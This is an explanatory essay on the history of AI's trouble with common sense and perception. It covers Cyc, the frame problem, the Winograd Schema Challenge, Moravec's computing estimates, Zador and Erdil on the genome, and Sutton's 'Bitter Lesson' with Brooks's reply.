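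In *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, Lenat (1995) argued that a program needs everyday knowledge to understand text, but cannot get that knowledge by reading until it understands text. He cited versions of Bar-Hillel's and Winograd's sentences and wrote that statistics and word frequency "do not resolve such questions". His team would therefore write about a million facts and rules by hand, after which the program could learn more by reading.

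The team wanted Cyc to contain facts that no encyclopaedia prints. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Lenat's team found frames and slots, which the ATIS programs used for flight requests, awkward for many facts. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three places at once, and a sentence about what one government believes another government wants contains one statement inside another. The team therefore moved to an extended form of predicate calculus, a logical notation that can express both. General rules also saved typing. Cyc had about 1,000 occupations, and a rule that two occupations are probably independent unless one is a kind of the other saved the team from entering about a million statements such as "Surgeons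 are rarely masons".

Most everyday facts have exceptions. For example, you can't normally see another person's heart, but a surgeon performing a heart operation can. At first the team gave every statement a numerical certainty, but such numbers become unmanageable when dozens of people invent them for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc came to treat most statements as true by default. When statements conflicted, it compared the arguments for and against a conclusion, sometimes using a further statement that one fact was less likely than another.

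Cyc also sorted its statements into contexts, each with its own assumptions. "Vampires don't exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" would contradict each other in a single list, so Cyc put them in different contexts. The fact about noses belonged to a context that assumed adequate light, while a context for total darkness could include the statement that nobody can see anything.

In simplified form, a store of this kind could settle the sentence about John's box as follows:

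1. Rule: if X is inside Y, then Y is bigger than X.
2. Fact: a toy box is bigger than a writing pen.
3. Fact: a playpen is bigger than a toy box.
4. Sentence: the toy box is inside the pen.
5. If "pen" means a writing pen, the rule makes the writing pen bigger than the toy box, which contradicts fact 2.
6. If "pen" means a playpen, the rule makes the playpen bigger than the toy box, which agrees with fact 3. The program chooses the playpen.

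The rule works for any container, so it would also resolve the ambiguity in the inkstand sentence, but only after somebody had entered the sizes of inkstands. Bar-Hillel had conceded that the paragraph about John might come from a fairy tale, where the usual sizes might not apply. Cyc could keep the sizes for such a story in a separate context.

### The frame problem

Writing down facts about a changing world also raises the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a program describes a kitchen with 1,000 facts and can reason about 100 actions. Picking up a cup changes where the cup is, but not the colour of the walls or the number of chairs. Listing every fact that each action leaves unchanged would take nearly 100,000 statements. The usual shortcut is a default rule that things stay as they are unless something abnormal happens.

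That shortcut can fail, as Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1986. In their example, an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and fires it at Freda's head. The program has a rule that anyone shot in the head with a loaded gun dies. By default, a loaded gun stays loaded and a living person stays alive. The program can conclude that the gun stayed loaded and Freda died, or that Freda stayed alive and the gun somehow became unloaded. Each conclusion breaks one default rule, so the rules give no reason to prefer the sensible one.

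R. V. Guha, Lenat's colleague, proposed that Cyc should prefer the version with the fewest changes without a known cause. Cyc had a rule that being shot with a loaded gun causes death, so Freda's death had a known cause and the emptying of the gun did not. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected in a 1997 paper, *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, that once Cyc is told that removing the bullets empties a gun, both changes have a known cause and the tie returns. One could reply that nobody in the story removed any bullets, but the story also doesn't state that the gun was still loaded when it went off, which is the point in question.

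Researchers now have standard methods for simple cases, in which one event happens at a time and the starting situation is known. Everyday situations often do not meet these conditions.

### Size and forecasts

According to Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, Lenat originally planned a ten-year project to encode 400 sample articles from a desk encyclopaedia, together with everything a reader would need to know to understand them. Halfway through, Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC: A Midterm Report*, argued that the work might finish within five more years. In a book published the same year, they put their chance of success at 50 to 60 per cent, and Lenat predicted a system with human-level breadth of knowledge early in the twenty-first century.

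| Year | Statements entered | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 1 million | great advances in learning and language understanding within ten years |
| 2002 | 1.5 million | Cyc would underlie almost all computer applications |
| 2016 | 5 million in the version for researchers | what was left to add was mostly specialist knowledge |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because the team sometimes removed redundant statements. Lenat thought the exact number unimportant, since one good rule can replace a million statements. By 2002 the project had used $60 million and 600 person-years, or about one person-day for every ten statements. The 2016 forecast comes from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), in which Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc. Yuxi Liu, in an essay quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), estimated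 the eventual total at about 30 million statements, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu concluded that Cyc had failed, because it never began to learn for itself by reading and experimenting, which Lenat had repeatedly predicted it would do.

### Vaughan Pratt's visit in 1994

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to put questions to Cyc. He did so in a short session in 1994 and published a report. Finney (2001) summarises Pratt's findings in a mailing-list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*.

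| Subject | In Cyc | Missing from Cyc |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | bread is a food | bread is not a drink |
| Hunger | lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | hunger and starvation are related |
| Planets | their relative sizes | their actual sizes |
| Sky | the Earth has an atmosphere | the sky is blue |

Cyc had a fact about hunger and a fact about death by starvation, but it could not draw a conclusion from them because nothing linked the two. Pratt told Stanford Magazine that Cyc could produce the fact that soup came in eight-ounce quantities but not the fact that people die without food.

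Pratt had also brought a long list of questions that he never got to ask. *CYC: Building HAL* (Stoffer, 2000), a student paper, quotes some of them. One was how much taller Tom is than Harry if Tom is three inches taller than Dick and Dick is two inches taller than Harry. Another was whether Tom can be taller than himself. Pratt wrote afterwards that he had expected too much.

Finney concluded that Cyc's answers depended on whether somebody had happened to enter a particular fact, and that few facts led to further conclusions. One short session is limited evidence, and by 2001 Cyc was about three times as large. Finney doubted that this growth would have changed the result, and he found no sign that anyone had repeated the test.

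### What Cyc was used for, and the argument over it

Lenat's 1995 article describes a prototype that looked for nonsense in company records, such as employees hired before they were born. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, was funded by contracts with government agencies and large firms. Cycorp said that Cyc outscored about a dozen other systems combined in a 1998 Pentagon test. Each team had loaded 300 pages of specialist data and then answered questions about them. Finney pointed out that the test rewarded combining entered facts, which Cyc's staff had practised for years, and did not test common sense. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to help find patients for medical studies, after staff added further knowledge to it. Doctors could type a request in English, and the system was supposed to explain why it had selected each patient.

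Lenat said in 1995 that he had begun the work "knowing we had little chance of success" but seeing no alternative. He accused other researchers of physics envy for hoping to find one elegant formula for thought that would fit on a T-shirt. He thought a collection of small theories covering the common cases of time, cause and substance would be enough, and did not claim to have solved those ancient problems. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) adds that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, needs a lot of data and cannot explain its results.

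Pratt thought Cyc's premise was wrong, and that researchers should improve machines' reasoning instead of filling them with facts. Copeland criticised Cyc's small theories. Cyc treated a substance such as gold as the set of all pieces of it, so if all the gold except somebody's gold teeth vanished, gold and those teeth would be the same thing. He predicted that such shortcuts would do little harm in a small store of knowledge but serious harm in a large one. Nobody outside the company could check, because Cycorp published very little.

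Ernest Davis of New York University, who works on common-sense reasoning, wrote in 2016 that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure" and used almost any other source of knowledge, including Wikipedia. He thought Cyc's customers must be reasonably satisfied, since they had paid for 30 years, but nobody had published enough to show what they were getting. Most of the published examples needed only simple reasoning about categories. Davis suggested demonstrating Cyc's value by using it to rule out impossible readings of text, one of the jobs Lenat had built it for. Researchers later released a set of test questions generated from Cyc. *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (Davis, 2020) found that the questions mostly reflected a huge catalogue of categories and "a random collection of inference techniques". One template, about whether an object would be damaged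 when it hit concrete, accounted for 247 questions.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed turning sentences like Winograd's into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The organisers would show a program one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that relied only on the words the two sentences share would be wrong half the time. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and people score about 95.

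The sentences were hard to write because both versions had to sound natural and simple word associations could not give the answer away. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three pairs an hour. The organisers would have rejected a sentence in which a racing car overtakes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

At the only contest, in 2016, six programs tried 60 pronoun problems, and the best scored 58 per cent. Most contestants had entered by hand only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones. In 2018 the language model BERT still did no better than chance on a related set. In May 2019 a version of BERT with extra training on pronoun problems scored 72.5 per cent on the original 273 sentences, and by November another model had scored 90.1 per cent.

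These models had learned to predict missing words in large amounts of text, and some then trained further on similar pronoun problems. Nobody had given them facts about suitcases or city councils. In one common method, the model puts each candidate in the pronoun's place and chooses the more probable sentence. Lenat was wrong that statistics could not settle such questions, although the statistics he had in mind in 1995 were far cruder. Bar-Hillel was right about which fact his sentence needed, but wrong that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning. A model can learn enough about relative sizes from text without anybody writing an encyclopaedia for it.

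The result also undermines Lenat's claim that a machine needed a million hand-written facts before it could learn from reading. But the models may have succeeded partly by acquiring everyday knowledge, so the result doesn't show that such knowledge was unnecessary. Cyc's disappointing record didn't refute the explanation either. Copeland had warned that the project might collapse under its own difficulty and leave researchers "little the wiser" about its assumptions. The explanation fits vision less well, since the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest learned to name objects from labelled photographs, without a store of everyday facts.

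The score of 90 per cent is also weaker evidence of common sense than the organisers had hoped. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and another of the challenge's organisers, concede that he was right. A program could answer 37 of the 273 sentences by simple word association, such as one in which a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. When other researchers corrected for this, for lenient scoring and for test material that had leaked into the training text, the models' scores dropped significantly.

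### Tests of common sense in 2026

Later tests have the same faults. In HellaSwag, a widely used one, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers found ungrammatical options in it, and that models often chose the same answer even when given an irrelevant description. Such models are probably judging the wording of the options.

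Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked whether scores on common-sense tests predict performance on tasks that require unstated social, physical or other everyday knowledge. They gave 23 models four established tests and four revised versions, then compared the results with performance on eight such tasks. The scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of the tasks. The revised tests ranked the models in much the same order as the established ones and were no better at prediction.

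*BrainBench* (2026) tests directly for the shortcuts with 100 questions that it describes as trivially easy for people. In March 2026, the best of eight leading models scored 80.3 per cent, and the average in the hardest categories was 40 per cent. The study attributes the failures to reliance on rules of thumb that usually work, rather than to missing knowledge. Stronger models have since appeared.

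Models trained to reason step by step have a related weakness, which *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners* (2026) measured in October. They were almost perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but much less likely to reason as people do where the two differ. For example, most people who are told "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" conclude that they will get nothing if they don't mow it, although that does not follow in formal logic.

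## Moravec's explanation: evolution and computing power

Unlike Lenat, who blamed the gap mainly on missing facts, Hans Moravec blamed it mainly on a shortage of computing power. He used evolution to explain why seeing takes so much more computing power than chess.

### Old skills and new ones

Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has been improving the parts of the brain that do it ever since. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that people were still rather bad at it. They hadn't noticed because, until computers arrived, they could only compare themselves with one another. Chess looks harder than seeing because few people play chess well and almost everyone sees well.

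Arithmetic is the extreme case. William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand and reached 707 digits in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer worked out more than a billion. Moravec's essay *Robots, After All* describes tens of billions of neurons straining to process about one digit a second. If somebody could rewire them as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the brain would be a million times faster than a computer running at 1 MIPS. (MIPS, a common measure of speed in the 1990s, stands for millions of instructions per second.)

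Moravec concluded from this that a computer needs little computing power to match people at reasoning, because the brain reasons so inefficiently. He thought matching people at seeing would take about as much computing power as the brain actually uses, because the brain handles vision efficiently.

### From the retina to the whole brain

To put a number on this, Moravec needed a part of the nervous system whose work he could compare with a working program. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye:

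1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, or 10 million detections.
3. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it takes about 100 million MIPS.

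The first three steps compare the retina with existing programs. The fourth scales the retina estimate up to the whole brain, assuming that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had changed his mind about how to do this scaling.

| Date of estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
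| Early 1970s | comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits | 1 trillion |
| 1988 | retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10 trillion |
| 1998 | retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion |

The last figure is the same as 100 million MIPS. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than retinal ones. The scaling is less reliable than it looks in the table. His 1998 article gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would bring the estimate back to 1 trillion, or 1 million MIPS. It also describes the retina as less than a centimetre square, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. With that area and his figure of half a millimetre for the retina's thickness, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 3 million MIPS.

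Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, instead estimated the brain's computing power from its synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and each one fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If one firing does about as much work as one multiplication and one addition, the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second. Moravec's 1998 figure is at the bottom of that range.

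The estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000. This difference matters much more for forecasting than for explaining why machines struggled with these tasks in the 1990s, because even the lowest estimate, a trillion operations a second, is 10,000 times what a personal computer could do in 1997.

### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, and Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. That was about 3 per cent of his estimate. Human brains did not evolve to play chess, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to the game. That would make him and Deep Blue about equal, as they were.

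Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, gave a higher instruction count in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, writing that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. The speed is also uncertain, since Campbell and colleagues measured 126 million positions a second, well below Moravec's 200 million.

| Instructions per position | Positions per second | Equivalent MIPS | Share of 100 million MIPS |
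|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 126 million | 2 million | 2% |
| 16,000 | 200 million | 3.2 million | 3% |
| 40,000 | 126 million | 5 million | 5% |
| 40,000 | 200 million | 8 million | 8% |

Moravec's figure of 3 per cent holds up reasonably well, but it is weak evidence about the brain. Nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov used his brain, and Moravec could just as easily have called a fiftieth or a twelfth plausible.

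Chess also turned out to need far less computing than Deep Blue used. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) measured how well Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, played as its thinking time was reduced. Its rating was 2,977 when it examined 137,000 positions a move and 2,802 when it examined 68,000. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2,860, so roughly 100,000 positions a move would have been enough to match him. The study concludes that a home computer of 1997 could have played at Kasparov's level if it had run Stockfish 8. The match in strength is approximate, because ratings of people and programs come from different pools of opponents, but Deep Blue examined 23 billion positions a move, about 200,000 times as many.

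The 3 million MIPS therefore measured Deep Blue's method rather than the difficulty of chess. Likewise, the 100 instructions per detection measured the robot vision programs of the time.

### The computers that researchers had

Computers became far more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the ones used for AI did not. Budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, so AI programs moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing about $10,000, all running at roughly 1 MIPS. The computing power available to AI began to rise in the 1990s. The table compares the speeds of personal computers given in Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) with his other estimates.

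| Machine or organ | MIPS |
|---|---|
| Typical computer used for AI, 1960–1990 | 1 |
| Personal computer, 1993 | 10 |
| Personal computer, 1995 | 30 |
| Personal computer, 1997 | over 100 |
| Sphinx II speech recogniser, 1992 | 15, plus 100 in special circuits |
| Human retina | 1,000 |
| Deep Blue, playing chess | 3 million |
| Human brain | 100 million |

Sphinx II, from Carnegie Mellon University, had a vocabulary of several thousand words and could take dictation from any English speaker after training on hundreds of hours of volunteers' recordings. Vision programs also lacked computing power. From thirty years of experiments, Moravec estimated that following a white line in live video took 1 MIPS, following a road took 100, and finding solid objects in clutter, which the turntable system had failed to do, would take about 10,000. Programs had found such objects at 10 MIPS, but they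 needed about an hour per scene.

Chess avoided the shortage of computing power because it attracted publicity. Computer companies lent their best machines, and IBM paid for special chips. Those chips could be used only for chess, though, and Moravec put Deep Blue's general-purpose power at just about 1,000 MIPS. For recognising faces, it would have been about as powerful as ten good personal computers.

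### The forecast for the 2020s

In 1998 Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He thought machines with humanlike performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Personal computers had to become about a million times faster than they were in 1997, which takes 20 doublings. That would take until 2017 if speed doubled every year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, or until 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, the pace of the 1980s.

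Moravec was nearly right about raw speed. Erdil puts the brain at about the power of an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip that costs far more than $1,000. But NVIDIA's fastest graphics card for games, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, also does about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. It reaches that speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once, so it suits neural networks well but is a poor fit for many other programs. The card's memory falls much further short. It holds about 32 billion bytes, one three-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, which was one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses.

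His forecasts for robots were less accurate. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients to appear between 2000 and 2010. They would need a computer doing a billion operations a second. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, the computers available to AI programs reached that speed in 2000, but the robots did not follow. By 1999, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec allowed more time. He expected machines to start to rival human intelligence in 2050, decades after the hardware became cheap.

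Moravec also got the order wrong. In 1991 he forecast that robots would first learn to see and move, and that only around 2030 to 2040 would their makers add a reasoning program to give them most human abilities. Instead, machines can already converse fluently and program competently, while robots still cannot work in just any kitchen.

### What faster computers made possible

John McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser, read an early version of the argument and disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times more processing power. He thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also pointed out that, by Moravec's own estimates, an existing machine should take about 160,000 seconds,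 or nearly two days, to fully process a picture of a million points. If speed were the only obstacle, somebody could have waited two days and shown the result, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

That argument works for a program that already exists but not for one that has to learn. At two days a picture, one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would take more than 6,000 years, and training needs many passes.

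Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, showed how much speed alone could do for learning. They used an ordinary neural network without convolution, the kind that had misread 4.7 per cent of LeCun's test digits in 1998, and trained it with the same method, back-propagation. But their network had five hidden layers and 12 million settings, and they trained it on freshly distorted copies of the training digits on every pass. It misread 0.35 per cent of the test digits, fewer than any earlier method. Training took 115 hours on a graphics card, which ran back-propagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor of the time. Processors in the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower than that ordinary processor, so the same training would have taken more than ten years.

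Ideas and data also mattered. Karpathy (2022) rebuilt a forerunner of LeNet-5 that LeCun's group had published in 1989. The original digits had been lost, so he took similar ones from LeCun's later collection. The original network took three days to train on a workstation, and the copy took 90 seconds on a laptop. Karpathy then tested changes that a researcher from 2022 could have made in 1989.

| Version | Test digits misread, out of 2,007 |
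|---|---|
| Methods and amount of data of 1989 | 82 |
| Modern training methods, same data | 32 |
| Methods of 1989, seven times the data | 54 |
| Modern methods and seven times the data | 24 |

The modern methods included shifting the pictures slightly and switching off random units during training. They did not enlarge the network, but they would have lengthened training from three days to nearly twelve. Researchers in 1989 were therefore held back partly by a lack of knowledge, which they would have gained slowly because each experiment took days. Karpathy thought that any further large improvement would have required a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

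Running a finished program takes much less computation than producing it. Small modern networks that name the object in a photograph need a few hundred million multiplications per picture, which a 1-MIPS computer with enough memory could have done within an hour. McCarthy was therefore closer to right about running such a program than about producing it. Moravec also saw this distinction, and expected large computers at the factory to do the training and robots with modest processors to use the results.

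Extra speed helps only methods that can use it to produce better answers. Game-tree search benefits immediately, because a faster machine looks further ahead. A neural network benefits if it has enough examples. Running the eigenface program a thousand times faster would not have corrected the names it got wrong. Researchers had understood neural networks in outline since the 1980s, and a lack of computing power explains why the networks took until 2012 to win at recognising objects. But they also needed labelled photographs, which faster computers did not provide.

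### Innate wiring and the size of the genome

Evolution may have given animals abilities that networks need extensive training to acquire. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, pointed out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt, so neither can have learned these skills from many examples. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice reared by another species still dig the shape their biological parents dig. Monkeys that have never seen a face also prefer faces the first time they see one, but every animal has to learn to recognise individuals.

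An artificial network usually starts with random settings and has no such inheritance. Zador mentions one that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million labelled examples. To get as many, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year. On this view, training a network has to replace both evolution and childhood learning. Designers supply a little of the inheritance through convolution, which builds in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture.

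Inheritance has a limit, however, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Specifying which neuron a connection targets takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list needs 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The human genome has 3 billion letters of four kinds, which can hold 6 × 10^9 bits. Even if the whole genome encoded wiring, it would be about 600,000 times too small for the full list, so it can contain only rules for wiring, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours".

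The genome's small size bears on Moravec's claim that the brain has "a billion years of experience" encoded in it, although he knew the genome was small and wrote that the brain starts as regular structures which learning then trims. Erdil and Zador agree that the genome is a bottleneck but draw different conclusions. Zador thinks that short rules can still produce most of an animal's behaviour. Erdil thinks that evolution designed the brain's general layout and its way of learning, and that nearly all the detail comes from experience. They disagree about how much behaviour a short set of rules can fix, which the size of the genome alone cannot settle.

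Erdil also doubts that computing power explains what machines still do badly. By his estimate of the brain's speed, a person's brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations over a thirty-year upbringing, or about 10^9 seconds. When he wrote, leading AI systems already used that much computing and far more data. If they still lagged behind people at some skill, the brain must have had a better method for it.

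Moravec expects the brain's methods to be best where a skill is old and where being good at it strongly affected survival and reproduction. Age alone is not enough, since basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. A better communicator gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly, so there was little pressure to improve. A long history also does not show that a skill was hard to evolve. McCarthy had made a related objection in 1976, noting that evolution apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms.

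Erdil's account also gives a reason why people misjudge difficulty. People differ little in traits that have been under strong selection. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician may produce ten times as much as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest, so they call chess hard and walking easy. Erdil suggests using this gap to forecast automation. The larger it is between an average person and the best after equal training, the sooner machines should manage the task. In December 2024 he predicted that machines would take on mathematics and programming early and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late, and this has mostly held in the two years since. He calls the gap one signal among many, since the amount of training data also matters.

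### Whether reasoning is a separate skill

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who also thinks the evidence for the paradox is selective, questions Moravec's claim that reasoning is comparatively easy for machines. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) notes that Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks in a given order. Such programs succeeded only in closed domains. Reasoning about ordinary life needs common-sense knowledge, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that there may be no general skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without that knowledge. Moravec partly conceded this when he wrote that reasoning works only because older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

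Reading a newspaper is an awkward case for the evolutionary account. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so according to that account reading should be as easy to program as chess. Yet the programs at TREC-8 in 1999 could match words but could not work out who had designed which bridge. Moravec addressed this kind of case in his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, where he wrote that people recognise written symbols the way their ancestors identified berries and mushrooms, so that new skills rely on older abilities. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because if a new skill can rely on older ones, its age no longer shows whether it will be easy to program.

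Narayanan suggests that machine reasoning is also limited by a shortage of knowledge about the world and by the lack of quick, reliable checks like those the rules of chess provide. A program cannot write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good. He added in January 2026 that reasoning well enough to replace experts in law or scientific research was still very much unsolved. Progress since then has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run the code. Those skills are recent, as Moravec's account requires, but so is law, where no program can check the answer.

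## Other explanations: unconscious skill, learning, bodies and the choice of problems

Moravec attributed the difference to how long ago human skills evolved and to a shortage of computing power. Some researchers who saw the same pattern thought the problem was that people cannot describe how they see. Others thought that programs had too few examples to learn from, or that computers lacked bodies. Still others suspected that the contrast came partly from which tasks researchers had compared.

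### Skills that people cannot describe

In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert connected a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer at MIT to make a robot that could build towers from children's blocks. It took them and their students several years. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) describes the programs the robot needed. Some found the edges of the blocks in the camera picture, and others recognised the hand. These made mistakes, so the team added programs that used touch sensors in the fingertips to confirm where things were. Other programs kept the arm's path clear, planned the work, and checked after each step that the planned result had happened.

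The robot also needed to know that it should not take its next block from the tower it was building. A block at the bottom of the tower is still a block, so somebody had to program the exception, which people never think of as a rule. Minsky wondered whether even a thousand small skills of this kind would be enough for a child to fill a pail with sand.

Marvin Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In his view, people become conscious of a mental process mainly when it goes wrong. They also forget how they learned to handle objects, because they learned in infancy, so the skill seems simple to them as adults. People are therefore unreliable judges of which tasks are simple.

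This matters most for programmers who write rules by hand, because they have to know the rules first. The rule for how a bishop moves can be stated in words. Someone who sees a mug on a table recognises it, but can't observe the steps by which their brain separated it from the table.

In his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky recalled that AI researchers knew from the start that logical deduction, by contrast, would be easy to program. He suspected that people use logic less to solve problems than to explain the solutions afterwards, to others and to themselves. If he was right, people have already put the kind of thinking they can report into a form that a machine can follow.

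McDermott made the same point about hearing. He argued that people do not know from observing themselves how they recognise a word, and that the connections in their brains might even work roughly like a hidden Markov model. He therefore thought it silly to argue that a computer using such models cannot be recognising words as people do because most people have never heard of the models and a word simply sounds familiar to them.

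But he said the same of chess masters, who cannot observe how a good move comes to mind, and a computer had just beaten the best of them. The rules of chess let Deep Blue replace much of Kasparov's judgement with search, so it did not need a description of his thinking. So a skill that people cannot describe is hard to program only if the program has no other way to do the task.

Minsky gave an example from outside games. In 1964 his student T. G. Evans finished a program that reasoned by analogy about geometric figures. Sceptics had assumed no machine could do this, and Minsky thought they had mistaken their own inability to explain analogy for a limit of computers.

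The argument from introspection explains why hand-written vision programs stalled, but not why systems that didn't depend on introspection also did poorly. The speech recognisers of the 1990s estimated their settings from recordings, so nobody had to describe how hearing works, yet they got 43 per cent of the words wrong in telephone conversations.

### Learning from examples

If people cannot state the rules, a program has to work them out from examples. On this view, the gap lasted because machines lacked the examples and the computing power to use them. The best-known argument for relying on learning is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton claimed that during seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computing power had beaten methods with built-in human knowledge "by a large margin".

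He described a pattern that recurs in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method with far more computing power overtakes their program. He thought researchers kept making this mistake because computing power changes little during a typical project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computing power.

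| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | human understanding of the game's structure | deep search on special hardware |
| Go | human knowledge, used to avoid searching | search, with position scores learned by self-play |
| Speech | knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | hidden Markov models, then deep learning |
| Vision | edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | neural networks using convolution |

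Speech is his clearest case, because both approaches entered the same US government competition in the 1970s and the statistical one won. Chess supports his argument less well, because Deep Blue depended on hand-made features as well as deep search. AlphaZero, which learned to score positions by playing itself, fits his argument much better.

In 1997 AI researchers did not expect neural networks to dominate the field. McDermott wrote that the press and some philosophers had hailed them as a radical change that would solve everything, but researchers had adopted them as one more technique "that appears to work some of the time", alongside hidden Markov models and game-tree search. He expected no big breakthroughs and preferred a steady supply of modest results.

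That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. LeNet-5 could read cheques, but a general statistical method did almost as well on the same digits, and no network could find a mug in a kitchen. Training sets were also small. LeNet-5 learned from a twentieth as many pictures as the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and speech recognisers of the 1990s had a tiny fraction of the recordings that current ones learn from.

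Sutton wrote little about where examples come from, although their source matters for his argument. In chess and Go, a program on a faster computer can produce more examples by playing more games against itself. In vision and speech, somebody has to take the photographs or record the conversations. Extra computing power alone would therefore have helped a Go program more than a face recogniser in 1997.

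A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human knowledge had moved to other parts of the successful systems rather than disappearing. People designed convolution, chose the network's structure and training procedure, collected the examples and used labels to specify what they wanted the system to learn.

Brooks also gave an example of what goes wrong when designers leave knowledge out. A network trained for self-driving cars took a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The colour a camera records depends on the light as well as the object, and tens of millions of training pictures had not taught the network to allow for that.

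He wanted researchers to count everything a method uses, including human ingenuity, computing and electricity. The computers in self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. He also pointed out that a person may learn from a handful of examples what a network needs billions of examples to learn.

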